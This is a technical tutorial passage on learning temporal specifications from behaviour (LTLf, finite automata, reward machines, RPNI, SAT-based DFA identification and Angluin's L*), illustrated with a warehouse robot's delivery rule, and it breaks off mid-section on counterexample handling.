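# Learning an agent's temporal goals from observed behaviour: automata learning and declarative process mining

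## What is learned from behaviour, and why not write it by hand

Specification learning means working out a formal rule about behaviour over time from records of that behaviour, which may come from a computer program, a robot, a company's order system or a person at work. The rule is usually a finite automaton or a formula of temporal logic, and either one sorts sequences of events into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Several research communities study the problem under different names. Software engineers call it specification mining, a term coined by Ammons, Bodík and Larus. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea back to attempts in the 1970s to generate properties of program code automatically. Researchers who study business processes mine rules from the logs of office software. Artificial intelligence researchers often want to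 find out what an agent, meaning anything that chooses actions, is trying to achieve.

### Traces, languages and automata

A learner works only with what someone chose to record at each step. A *proposition* is a statement that is true or false at each step, such as "the robot holds an object". A *trace* is a finite sequence of sets, each containing the propositions true at that step. Every possible set is one letter of an alphabet, so k propositions give 2^k letters. Many applications need fewer letters. *Declarative Process Specifications* (Di Ciccio and Montali, 2022), a survey of rule mining for business processes, assumes that exactly one activity happens at each step, so each letter is the name of an activity.

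For a warehouse robot, three such letters might be p for a pickup, d for a delivery and o for anything else. The trace pod records a pickup, then some other event, then a delivery. A *language* is a set of traces, and a *specification* is a rule that separates acceptable traces from unacceptable ones. For most purposes a specification is the language of traces it accepts, so two rules worded differently are the same specification if they accept the same traces. Even three letters yield infinitely many traces, so a specification needs a finite description instead of a list of traces.

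A *deterministic finite automaton*, or DFA, is one such description. It consists of a finite set of states, an alphabet, a starting state, a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each pair of state and letter, and a subset of the states marked as accepting. The DFA processes a trace letter by letter from the starting state, following the transitions, and accepts the trace if it ends in an accepting state. Its only memory is the current state, so it cannot count without limit. For example, no DFA can enforce "as many deliveries as pickups" for a robot that may carry any number of objects, because the number carried can exceed any fixed number of states.

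### Temporal logic on finite traces

Formulas describe languages more compactly. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not", and computer scientists first used it for programs that run forever. Its finite-trace version, LTLf, keeps the syntax and changes the meaning at the end of the trace. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), define when a formula is true at a given step of a trace. With steps numbered 1 to n, the clauses for the four main operators are these:

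- X φ ("next") is true at step i if step i + 1 exists and φ is true there.
- F φ ("eventually") is true at step i if φ is true at some step from i to n.
- G φ ("always") is true at step i if φ is true at every step from i to n.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j, with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 1. The definition covers only traces with at least one step.

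On a finite trace, X φ is false at the last step whatever φ is, because there is no next step. As a result, "not X φ" and "X not φ" are not equivalent. A second operator, *weak next*, is always true at the last step. On infinite traces, G F φ means that φ happens infinitely often, and F G φ means that φ eventually holds for good. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace both mean that φ is true at the last step.

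### The delivery rule

The example that serves throughout is a rule for the warehouse robot: after every pickup there is a delivery before any further pickup. In LTLf it reads

G(p → X(¬p U d)).

The formula ¬p U d requires a delivery at some point and no pickup before it. The X starts that requirement at the step after the pickup, and G with the arrow imposes it after every pickup in the trace. Declare, a language of rule templates for business processes, includes this rule as the template AlternateResponse.

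A DFA for the same rule has three states. It starts in *idle*, which is accepting. A pickup leads from idle to *carrying*, which is not accepting, and any other letter leaves the DFA in idle. From carrying, a delivery leads back to idle, the letter o changes nothing, and a second pickup leads to *failed*. The failed state is not accepting, and every letter leads back to it. Five short traces show how the DFA runs.

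| Trace | States visited | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| pd | idle, carrying, idle | accept |
| d | idle, idle | accept |
| pod | idle, carrying, carrying, idle | accept |
| p | idle, carrying | reject |
| ppd | idle, carrying, failed, failed | reject |

The single letter d passes because the rule constrains only what follows a pickup; a delivery out of nowhere is odd but breaks nothing. The trace p fails for a different reason from ppd. A robot that has just picked something up can still put matters right, whereas after two pickups in a row no continuation helps. (The DFA also accepts the empty trace, on which the formula has no truth value. That is a matter of convention.)

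### From formula to automaton

The rule has both forms because every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA, one that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula. De Giacomo and Vardi showed this in 2013 by way of an intermediate kind of automaton. The idea is that each state stands for the obligations still open. If φ is the delivery rule, the only obligation at the start is φ itself, and reading d or o leaves it unchanged. Reading p adds a second obligation, ¬p U d, to be met from the next step on. A delivery discharges it, and another pickup before then makes it impossible to meet. The state is idle when only φ is open, carrying when both obligations are open, and failed when the second can no longer be met.

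The DFA can be very large because a formula generally offers several ways to meet its obligations. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* (2015), first build a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several next states for the same letter and accepts a trace if some path through it succeeds. This automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. They then make it deterministic with the standard subset construction, in which each DFA state is the set of states the first automaton might be in, so N states can become 2^N. Together, the two steps are doubly exponential. Ignoring constants, a formula of size n may need 2^(2^n) states, which is more than four billion for n = 5.

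Translating formulas into automata is usually manageable in practice. *DeepDFA*, a 2026 paper on building temporal logic into neural networks, describes the automata as "often quite small in practice". In the experiments of *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026), the translation exceeded a five-minute limit on only 30 of 1,145 competition benchmarks, although these benchmarks somewhat favour the method because all their formulas break up into smaller parts joined by "and".

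However, some DFAs have no equivalent LTLf formula, because LTLf has exactly the expressive power of star-free regular expressions, which is strictly less than that of automata. For example, no LTLf formula can check that a trace has an even number of steps, although a two-state DFA can. Automata and formulas can both express the delivery rule, but in general the choice of which to learn partly determines which rules can be found.

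### Why not write the rule by hand

The delivery rule is short but easy to get wrong. Without the X, it becomes G(p → (¬p U d)), which forbids pickups altogether because the until must hold at the pickup step itself, where ¬p is false and, with one event per step, d is false too. Simplifying the rule to G(p → F d) makes ppd acceptable, because a single delivery at the end satisfies the formula for both pickups. Replacing X with weak next makes the trace p acceptable while po remains unacceptable, so the robot may stop for good with an object in its gripper, but only if it stops immediately after the pickup. Bathie and colleagues write X! for the ordinary next and plain X for the weak one, so copying the delivery rule unchanged into their notation produces this defective version.

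Researchers tend to accept that specifications are hard to write by hand. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025), a survey of methods for learning LTL, calls writing specifications tedious and error-prone, and the resulting specifications a major bottleneck for formal verification, the mathematical checking of systems against their requirements. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a third of the formulas were wrong in a survey of people around a research symposium on LTLf. In some uses, a wrong specification is worse than a missing one, because software that builds a controller from a formula will build one that satisfies the formula even if the formula contains a mistake.

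The other reason to learn from behaviour is that an expert, human or artificial, may be unable to put a task into words despite performing it well and being able to tell a good run from a bad one. *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, 2020) starts from this situation.

Even with learning, someone has to choose the traces, the letters and the kind of rule to look for, and a poor choice of any of them can produce a wrong rule, just as a missing X does.

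### What happens, what is permitted, what the agent wants

Suppose the warehouse keeps a log of a thousand shifts. In every shift, the robot picks up an object, travels for exactly two steps and delivers it, which the log records as pood, pood, pood. A learner could recover at least three things from this log.

One thing to learn is a model of what happens. In this log, two o's and a delivery follow every pickup, and an automaton that accepts only such traces predicts the robot well. But it would also flag pd as abnormal, although nobody would object to a faster delivery. A rule for what is permitted is looser. Di Ciccio and Montali draw a related contrast between "closed" process models, which allow only the runs their designers foresaw, and "open" ones, which allow everything that no constraint forbids. The delivery rule is open in this sense because it allows journeys of any length.

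An agent's *goal* is the specification it is trying to satisfy, or ought to satisfy, as opposed to what it actually does. A robot that stands still all day produces the trace ooo and obeys the delivery rule, so the rule alone is unlikely to be the purpose of the thousand shifts. The robot's goal may be to empty the shelf, or to end up at the drop-off point, where the charger is. An agent can also fail at its goal, by dropping things or misjudging a distance, and then its traces break a rule it was trying to follow.

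The differences become visible when circumstances change. If someone opens a door that shortens the journey to one step, the model of what happens starts to mispredict, but the permission rule still holds. Someone who knew the goal could have predicted whether the robot would use the door. Yet all three may take the form of a DFA over the letters p, d and o, and the diagram alone doesn't show which one it is. That depends on where the traces came from and how the result will be used. Using the model of what happens as a permission rule leads to false alarms, and using it as a goal for a new robot would make that robot deliberately delay for two steps.

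### Agents, policies and reward machines

Describing an agent's goals requires a model of its options, usually a *Markov decision process*. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) defines this as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the future depends on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. In the standard setting, an optimal policy maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards.

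Goals over time are hard to express this way. Suppose the state records where the robot stands and whether its gripper has just closed or just opened, but not whether the gripper holds anything. If the robot were rewarded for every opening at the drop-off point, it would earn the most by standing there and opening an empty gripper over and over. The right reward depends on history, specifically on whether there has been a pickup since the last delivery.

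Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) proposed the *reward machine* in *Reward Machines* to supply the missing memory. It is a finite automaton that reads events and outputs a reward on each transition. A *labelling function* L turns each state of the environment into a letter, here p, d or o. When the robot moves from s to s′, the machine moves from its own state u to u′ = δ(u, L(s′)) and outputs the reward attached to that transition. The pair (s, u) contains everything about the past that affects the reward, so the reward is Markovian again and ordinary learning algorithms can search for a policy π(a | s, u). For the delivery robot, the machine can reuse the states idle, carrying and failed, with a reward of 1 on the transition from carrying to idle and 0 everywhere else, so the robot no longer gets a reward for opening an empty gripper.

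Those rewards add information that the delivery rule didn't contain. The DFA accepts both ooo and pd, but the reward machine gives a reward for the delivery and none for standing still. Some versions, including the one in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), add an accepting state for a finished task and a rejecting state for an irrecoverable failure, which makes them more like DFAs. Writing a reward machine by hand is no easier than writing a formula. Shehab and colleagues describe the work as labour-intensive and prone to errors that can lead to unintended robot behaviour.

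### Kinds of evidence

What a learner can recover depends heavily on what information comes with the traces, and often there is none. An *event log* is the collection of traces that an information system records, one for each case handled. It shows what happened but not what would have been wrong. Neider and Roy note that such *positive* traces alone make the problem ill-posed, because the smallest formula that fits them is "true", which accepts everything. A language containing only the recorded traces fits equally well and is no more useful. The learner therefore needs a further preference, such as for the most restrictive formula below a certain size. Unacceptable traces would help, but collecting them from a self-driving car or a medical device may put people at risk.

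Labelling traces as acceptable or unacceptable rules out some formulas, but several can still fit. Suppose someone marks the five traces in the table, with pd, d and pod as acceptable and p and ppd as unacceptable. The delivery rule fits these labels, but so does the shorter formula F d ∧ ¬X p, "there is a delivery, and the second event is not a pickup", which wrongly accepts pdp, where the robot ends the shift with an object in its gripper. Labelling pdp as unacceptable removes this formula, but others remain. ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon (2026), in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)*, show that in most fragments of LTL, some formulas cannot be singled out by any finite set of labelled finite traces. In their simplest case, applied to the robot, no finite sample separates "a delivery happens eventually" from every rule of the form "a delivery happens within the first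 k steps", because k can always exceed the length of the longest trace in the sample. Real labels may also be mistaken, in which case a formula that fits all of them is undesirable.

A learner that can ask questions has an advantage because it doesn't have to wait for an informative trace to appear. It can use a *membership query* to ask whether a particular trace, such as pdp, is acceptable. It can also use an *equivalence query* to ask whether a complete hypothesis is correct. If the hypothesis is wrong, the learner receives a *counterexample*, a trace on which the hypothesis and the target disagree. Someone or something has to know the answers, and equivalence queries are very hard for a person to answer.

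The learner may also be given *demonstrations*, which are traces from an agent that is trying, perhaps imperfectly, to achieve the goal. Unlike a positive trace, a demonstration reflects the agent's choice among the things it could have done, so the alternatives it passed over are also informative if the learner knows what they were. If ppd never occurs in the demonstrations, the goal may rule it out, or the gripper may simply lock until the robot reaches the drop-off point. The learner needs a model of the environment to tell which. Even complete knowledge of the agent's policy may not identify the reward machine, since, as Shehab and colleagues observe, several reward machines can make the same policy optimal. Some differences between these machines are harmless, such as giving a reward of 2 for each delivery instead of 1. But other machines agree with the true one throughout the warehouse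 where the demonstrations took place and differ from it in another warehouse.

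## Learning an automaton from recorded examples

### What positive traces can settle

Whether a learner can recover a rule from recorded traces depends first on whether the traces are labelled. E. Mark Gold formalised this question in 1967. In his model, *identification in the limit*, a learner receives an endless sequence of traces and guesses the language behind them after each one. It succeeds if from some point on it keeps giving the same correct guess, although it may never be able to detect that it has reached that point.

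*Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) defines two forms in which the traces can arrive. A *text* contains only positive traces and eventually includes every trace of the language, in any order and with any repetitions. An *informant* eventually includes every possible trace, each correctly labelled as positive or negative. A learner that always outputs the same language trivially learns that language, so the interesting question is whether a single learner can identify whichever language in a class the traces come from.

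The class of all finite languages can be learned from a text. The learner guesses exactly the set of traces seen so far, which eventually contains the whole language. Adding a single infinite language makes the class unlearnable from a text. One such language is (pd)*, the language of complete rounds, which contains the empty trace ε, pd, pdpd and so on. Suppose a learner could identify (pd)* and every finite language, and an opponent chooses the traces. The opponent presents ε repeatedly until the learner guesses {ε}. The learner must eventually do so, because ε repeated forever is a text for {ε}. The opponent then presents pd until the learner guesses {ε, pd}, then pdpd, and so on. The whole sequence is a text for (pd)*, yet the learner changes its guess infinitely often.

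A language is *regular* if some DFA accepts it. The regular languages include every finite language and also infinite ones such as (pd)*, so no learner can identify all regular languages from positive traces alone, however much computing power it has.

Labels remove this difficulty. The learner can list all DFAs in a fixed order and always guess the first one that agrees with every label so far. Only finitely many wrong DFAs come before the first correct one, and each mislabels some trace that the informant eventually includes, ruling it out. This method, *identification by enumeration*, is far too slow for large problems. With three states, three letters and a fixed starting state, there are already 3^9 × 2^3 = 157,464 DFAs.

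### Tell-tale sets

Gold's result does not rule out learning smaller classes from positive traces, and in 1980 Dana Angluin showed which classes can be learned this way. A *tell-tale* for a language L is a finite set T of traces from L such that no language in the class contains T and is a proper subset of L. Once the learner has seen every trace in T, it can guess L without risk of choosing too large a language. The language (pd)* has no tell-tale in the class of all regular languages, because any finite set of its traces is itself a smaller regular language.

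Every class that is learnable from text has a tell-tale for each of its languages. Conversely, a class is learnable if a program can list the members of each tell-tale, even if the program never signals that a list is complete. Lange and colleagues sketch the proof. The learner guesses the first language that contains all the traces seen so far and whose tell-tale members listed so far are all among those traces. Suppose it settles on L′ when the target is L. Then L′ contains all of L, and the tell-tale of L′ lies inside L. By the definition of a tell-tale, L cannot be a proper subset of L′, so the two are equal.

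Tell-tales are easy to find when each trace belongs to only finitely many languages in the class. A tell-tale for L can consist of any one trace of L plus, for each language in the class that contains that trace and is a proper subset of L, a trace of L that the subset lacks. Every finite class meets this finiteness condition, including the class of all combinations of a finite set of rule templates over a finite list of activities.

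Small differences in how an infinite class of languages is defined can determine whether positive traces suffice to learn it. Angluin considered languages described by concatenation and repetition only, with no "or". Positive traces suffice for these if repetition means "one or more times", but not if it means "zero or more times", at least when the alphabet has two or more letters.

### Merging states

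Practical methods start from the sample instead of a list of all automata. The standard one is RPNI (Regular Positive and Negative Inference), which Oncina and García published in 1992. Guha, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms*, describe it in roughly these steps:

1. Build a *prefix tree* from the positive traces, with one state for each prefix. A state is accepting if a positive trace ends there, so the tree accepts the positive traces and nothing else.
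2. List all pairs of states in a fixed order, with shorter prefixes first and alphabetical order among prefixes of equal length.
3. Take the next pair and merge the two states. If the merged state has two transitions on the same letter, merge their targets too, and repeat until the automaton is deterministic again.
4. If the result accepts a negative trace, undo the merge. Otherwise keep it. Return to step 3 until no pairs remain.

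All the generalisation happens in step 3. Merging can create loops and can only add traces to the language, which is why *An Automaton Learning Approach to Solving Safety Games over Infinite Graphs* (2016) treats it as a means of generalisation. The negative traces limit how far merging can generalise.

Suppose the warehouse supplies two positive traces, ε and pd, and two negative ones, p and ppd. The prefix tree has three states in a row, for the prefixes ε, p and pd, and the first and last are accepting. RPNI tries three merges.

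| States to merge | Resulting automaton | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| p and ε | accepts p, a negative trace | undo |
| pd and ε | accepts ε, pd, pdpd and so on | keep |
| pd and p | accepts p, because pd is now the same state as ε | undo |

RPNI therefore returns an automaton for (pd)*. It agrees with all four labels, but it rejects d and pod, which the delivery rule allows. No positive trace in the sample contains o or a delivery without a pickup, so the automaton lacks the transitions it needs to accept these traces, and a missing transition counts as a rejection. Adding an explicit failed state makes the error easier to locate. The automaton then has the same three states as the DFA for the delivery rule, and only three transitions are wrong: d and o from idle, and o from carrying, all lead to failed. The negative trace ppd made no difference because the negative trace p was enough to block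 both bad merges.

Without negative traces, every merge would succeed, leaving one state that accepts any sequence of pickups and deliveries. Methods for unlabelled traces therefore need another way to limit merging. The *k-tails* algorithm merges two states only if the same sequences of up to k letters lead from each to acceptance. The user chooses k, which determines how far the algorithm generalises. On the positive traces ε and pd, setting k = 1 gives (pd)*, while k = 2 prevents every merge, so the automaton accepts only the two recorded traces.

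### Characteristic samples

A *characteristic sample* of a language, for a given learning algorithm, is a finite set of correctly labelled traces from which the algorithm returns an automaton for exactly that language, even if any further correctly labelled traces are added. For RPNI, the sample must include traces that use every transition that can lead to acceptance and traces that distinguish every pair of states that RPNI might wrongly merge.

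The four warehouse traces meet neither requirement. Adding d, o and pod as positive traces supplies the missing transitions, but the learned automaton is now too lax instead of too strict. When RPNI reaches the prefix po, it first tries to merge it with ε, and nothing in the sample prevents this. The resulting automaton treats one step of waiting as a delivery, so it accepts po, where the robot ends its shift with an object in its gripper. Labelling po as negative blocks the merge. RPNI then merges po with p instead, which correctly puts the o loop on the carrying state. The positive traces ε, d, o, pd and pod and the negative traces p and po form a characteristic sample of the delivery rule for RPNI.

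Every regular language has a characteristic sample for RPNI whose size is at most polynomial in the number of states of its smallest DFA. A cooperative teacher who knows the rule can therefore teach it with fairly few examples. But a learner can't check whether its sample is characteristic, because that depends on the language it is trying to find. A thousand recordings of pood add the same five prefixes to the tree as one recording.

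### Better merges and exact search

RPNI keeps the first merge that breaks no label, even if hardly any evidence supports it, and an early mistake affects everything that follows. *Evidence-driven state merging* (EDSM) orders merges by score. It also puts the negative traces into the prefix tree, so states are accepting, rejecting or unknown. A merge's score is the number of accepting states it joins to accepting states plus the number of rejecting states it joins to rejecting states, including in the further merges that determinism forces, as Heule and Verwer describe it in *Using a satisfiability solver to identify deterministic finite state automata*. EDSM carries out the merge with the highest score, then recalculates the scores. It took first place in the Abbadingo competition in DFA learning, according to *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars* (2025).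 *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) still calls it the state of the art for learning DFAs from a fixed sample.

EDSM is greedy, so it may miss the smallest DFA that fits. Heule and Verwer's 2010 paper, *Exact DFA Identification Using SAT Solvers*, gives a method that finds it with a *SAT solver*, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. The translation treats the k states of the unknown DFA as k colours and assigns a colour to each state of the prefix tree, including the negative branches. It uses three kinds of variable:

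- x(v, i) is true if tree state v has colour i.
- y(a, i, j) is true if letter a leads from colour i to colour j.
- z(i) is true if colour i is accepting.

The formula requires every tree state to have a colour, and no accepting tree state may share a colour with a rejecting one. If a tree state has colour i and its successor on letter a has colour j, then y(a, i, j) must be true. For each a and i, y(a, i, j) may be true for at most one j, which makes the automaton deterministic. A direct translation compares pairs of tree states and needs on the order of k²n² clauses for n tree states. Using the y variables reduces this to the order of k²n.

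Tree states that can't be merged with one another need different colours, so the size of a large group of them gives a lower bound on k. The solver starts with that many colours and adds one each time it proves that no solution exists. The first solution it finds gives a smallest DFA that fits the sample, because either the lower bound or the failure with one colour fewer rules out a smaller one. Heule and Verwer concentrated on the larger targets, with 16 to 21 states, in a standard collection of random problems. Their method and two search procedures built on state merging all solved every problem, taking no more than about five minutes on each one. The merging searches were faster on average, but the SAT method with added redundant clauses did best on the hardest problems.

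On the original four warehouse traces, exact search finds a stranger automaton than RPNI does. One state is too few, because ε is positive and p is negative. With two states, a pickup must lead from the accepting state to the rejecting one, and a delivery must lead back. A second pickup must also return to the accepting state, because if the automaton stayed in the rejecting state, the following d would make it accept ppd. To reject ppd, d must then lead from the accepting state to the rejecting one. Every p and every d switches the state, so the smallest DFA accepts traces of p's and d's of even length. It rejects d and accepts pp, which is two pickups with no delivery. EDSM learns the same automaton.

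Even the seven traces that are characteristic for RPNI are not enough for exact search to identify the correct automaton. Several two-state automata still fit them, including the one for G(p → F d), the faulty simplification that lets a single delivery count for several pickups.

### How hard the problem is

Solvers do well on problems of moderate size, but the general problem is hard. Gold proved in 1978 that deciding whether some DFA with k states fits a labelled sample is NP-complete. Finding the smallest DFA is therefore impossible in polynomial time unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. According to Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe (2024), Pitt and Warmuth showed in 1993 that no efficient algorithm can find a nearly smallest DFA in general either. RPNI runs in polynomial time because it doesn't guarantee how small its DFA will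 be.

Kearns and Valiant (1994) showed that predicting the labels an unknown DFA gives to new traces is also hard, even if the learner doesn't have to find a small DFA, provided that certain problems in cryptography are hard. Their result uses the *probably approximately correct* (PAC) framework, in which labelled traces are drawn at random from an unknown distribution. The learner must work in polynomial time and, with high probability, produce a predictor that is rarely wrong on further traces from the same distribution. An efficient learner that did even slightly better than guessing could be used to invert the RSA encryption function, or to factor certain products of two large primes, efficiently. This is consistent with RPNI having small characteristic samples, because random traces from some distributions may never include such a sample.

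The result places no restriction on the form of the predictor, so it also applies to neural networks. In *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting*, Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade (2025) asked whether richer labels would help. Their learner receives positive traces with labels showing, after every step, whether the trace so far is acceptable and which next letters could still lead to an acceptable trace. These labels make some simple classes much easier to learn. For example, if the rule fixes the bits at certain positions in a string, one example reveals the whole rule.

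DFAs in general remain hard to learn even with these labels. The proof starts with a hard DFA A that accepts only strings of N bits, and builds another that accepts an N-bit string u followed by one more bit if A accepts u or the extra bit is 1. Every u followed by 1 is then a positive example. Its labels are the same whatever A is, except for the one that records whether a 0 could come after u. That label is equivalent to whether A accepts u, so the learner gets no more information than an ordinary label would give. A 2023 workshop paper by the same researchers had argued that efficient learning was possible with such labels, but they now state that the claim was incorrect.

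The cryptographic assumption came under scrutiny in November 2026, when a rumour spread that AI had found a fast way to factor large numbers. It grew from a statement by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had unpublished results relevant to codebreaking. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) described frenzied speculation without evidence, and America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) found no published factoring algorithm as of 28 November. Google Research did publish related papers, but a security executive quoted in BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) said they only prove the running time of an existing method without relying on unproven assumptions.

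So by the end of November, nobody had published a refutation of the assumption. Aaronson himself rejected the rumour of a *practical* polynomial-time method, as EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) reported. That leaves open a polynomial-time algorithm too slow to break any real key, which would still refute the assumption. The assumption covers only ordinary computers, since a large quantum computer could factor efficiently with Shor's algorithm.

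Fast factoring would remove this reason for thinking DFAs are hard to learn, but it wouldn't show that they are easy to learn. *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025) proves that regular expressions are hard to learn, under assumptions unrelated to factoring. This doesn't replace Kearns and Valiant's result, because a regular expression can be exponentially shorter than the equivalent DFA. An algorithm could therefore be efficient relative to the size of the DFA but slow relative to the size of the expression.

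### Why small automata

Heule and Verwer justify the search for the smallest DFA by Occam's razor, on the grounds that a smaller automaton is a simpler and therefore better explanation of the examples. But the smallest DFA can be a poor explanation. For the four warehouse traces it is the even-length automaton, which is implausible as a rule for a robot. Size also depends on the notation. No LTLf formula expresses even length, so a learner that prefers short LTLf formulas could never return it.

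A sound argument for preferring small automata relies on there being few of them. Suppose a DFA is wrong on more than 5% of the traces that the warehouse produces. The chance that it fits m independent, correctly labelled traces is at most 0.95^m. There are 157,464 DFAs with three states over three letters, so the chance that any such inaccurate DFA among them fits all m traces is at most 157,464 × 0.95^m, which falls below 5% at about m = 300. If a learner finds a three-state DFA that fits 300 random traces, we can therefore be 95% confident that the DFA is wrong on no more than 5% of future traces, but four traces are too few to give this assurance.

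The same guarantee holds for any other list of 157,464 automata, however large the automata are, if the list is fixed before anyone sees the traces. A preference for few states is therefore a choice of which rules to consider first, and it works well if real rules tend to have small automata. The guarantee also covers only traces from the same source. If the robot's gripper locks after each pickup, ppd never occurs. A DFA that accepts ppd can then have an error rate of zero in this warehouse even though it gets the delivery rule wrong.

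## Learning an automaton by asking questions: Angluin's L*

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns the smallest DFA for any regular language by asking questions instead of learning from recordings. It needs a *teacher*, which can be anything that answers membership and equivalence queries correctly. Angluin called such a teacher "minimally adequate".

### Telling prefixes apart

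L* builds on a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s. A continuation z *distinguishes* two prefixes u and v if exactly one of the traces uz and vz is acceptable. If no continuation distinguishes them, the prefixes are equivalent, and a DFA can be in the same state after reading either one. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a language is regular if and only if its prefixes fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and its smallest DFA has exactly one state for each class.

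Under the delivery rule, p and pp are both unacceptable, but the continuation d distinguishes them, because pd is acceptable and ppd is not. No continuation distinguishes p from po, or pp from ppd. The strings fall into three classes, whose shortest members are ε, p and pp, and these correspond to the states idle, carrying and failed. The rule "as many deliveries as pickups" has infinitely many classes, because d completes p but not pp, dd completes pp but not p, and so on, so no DFA can check it.

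One distinguishing continuation proves that two prefixes belong to different classes, but trying continuations can never prove that they belong to the same class, because there are infinitely many to try. L* therefore gives the prefixes the same state until it finds a continuation that separates them.

### The observation table

L* keeps a set S of prefixes and a set E of suffixes, and records the teacher's answers in a table. The table has a row for each prefix in S and each one-letter extension of those prefixes, and a column for each suffix in E. The entry in row s and column e is 1 if the trace se is acceptable and 0 otherwise.

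The table is *closed* if the row of every extension equals the row of some prefix in S. Otherwise, some transition leads to a state that the learner has not yet included. The table is *consistent* if, whenever two prefixes in S have equal rows, appending the same letter to both gives two strings with equal rows. Otherwise, one state would need two different transitions on the same letter.

The algorithm runs as follows:

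1. Start with S = {ε} and E = {ε}, and fill the table with membership queries. Fill any new entries in the same way after each later step.
2. If the table is not closed, add to S an extension whose row matches no row in S.
3. If two prefixes in S have equal rows but their extensions by a letter a differ in the column of a suffix e, add the suffix ae to E.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the table is closed and consistent. Then build a DFA with one state for each different row in S. On letter a, the state for s leads to the state whose row equals that of sa. A state is accepting if its entry in the ε column is 1.
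5. Ask an equivalence query about this DFA. If the teacher returns a counterexample, add it and all its prefixes to S and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

### The delivery rule, worked in full

The first four membership queries show that ε, d and o are acceptable and p is not. No prefix in S has the same row as p, so the learner adds p to S. Three more queries show that pd is acceptable and that pp and po are not. The table is now closed, with two different rows. It is also consistent, because no two prefixes in S have equal rows.

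The first hypothesis therefore has two states. A pickup leads to the rejecting state, a delivery leads back to the accepting one, and o leaves the state unchanged. This is the DFA for G(p → F d), the faulty simplification in which one delivery satisfies the requirement for any number of earlier pickups.

The teacher returns ppd, the shortest trace on which this DFA is wrong. L* adds pp and ppd to S and asks about the new extensions ppp, ppo, ppdp, ppdd and ppdo, all of which are unacceptable. Now p and pp have equal rows, but pd is acceptable and ppd is not, so the table is inconsistent. L* repairs this by adding d to E and fills the new column with nine more queries.

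| Prefix | Alone | Followed by d | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 1 | idle |
| p | 0 | 1 | carrying |
| pp | 0 | 0 | failed |
| ppd | 0 | 0 | failed |
| *Extensions:* d, o, pd | 1 | 1 | idle |
| po | 0 | 1 | carrying |
| ppp, ppo, ppdp, ppdd, ppdo | 0 | 0 | failed |

The table now has three different rows and is again closed and consistent. The second hypothesis is the three-state DFA for the delivery rule, and the teacher confirms it. The learner has asked 21 membership queries and two equivalence queries. It did not need to ask about ppd, because the counterexample had already shown that the hypothesis wrongly accepted it. Seven labelled traces are enough for RPNI, but only someone who already knows the rule can choose them.

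### Why it stops, and after how many questions

Let n be the number of states in the smallest correct DFA. If two rows differ in some column, that column's suffix distinguishes their prefixes, so the prefixes belong to different Myhill–Nerode classes. The table can therefore never have more than n different rows. Each repair in step 2 or 3 increases the number of different rows in S, so L* makes at most n − 1 repairs.

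Each counterexample also forces at least one repair. A DFA built from a closed and consistent table agrees with every entry in it. If adding the counterexample led to no repair, step 4 would produce the same DFA as before, which misclassifies the counterexample even though it is now in the table. L* therefore receives at most n − 1 counterexamples and makes at most n equivalence queries.

The number of membership queries is at most the number of table entries. With k letters and counterexamples of length at most m, S has at most n + m(n − 1) prefixes and E has at most n suffixes, so the table has at most n(k + 1)(n + m(n − 1)) entries. For the delivery rule this bound is 108, while L* needed only 21 queries.

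Neither kind of query is enough alone. After any finite number of membership queries, infinitely many regular languages still fit the answers, so the learner cannot know when to stop. A learner that knows the number of states can tell when to stop, but the search can still take exponentially long. Suppose the robot has a lock that opens only for one secret code of 20 binary digits, so only one trace is acceptable. The smallest DFA has 22 states. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) proved that finding such a code can take 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 queries, because each answer may rule out only one code. This holds even with equivalence queries, if the teacher answers them only yes or no. If the teacher must give a counterexample, a single equivalence query about the DFA that rejects everything reveals the code.

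A learner that can ask only equivalence queries can still identify the language by enumeration, and it can stop as soon as the teacher confirms a DFA. But *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* reports a proof that no method using only these queries can learn all regular languages in polynomial time.

### Getting more out of a counterexample

The original L* adds every prefix of a counterexample to the table, although usually only one point in the trace matters. Suppose the teacher returns a pickup, 97 other events, a second pickup and a delivery instead of ppd. L* then adds about a hundred prefixes and all their extensions, and needs 506 membership queries to learn a three-state DFA.

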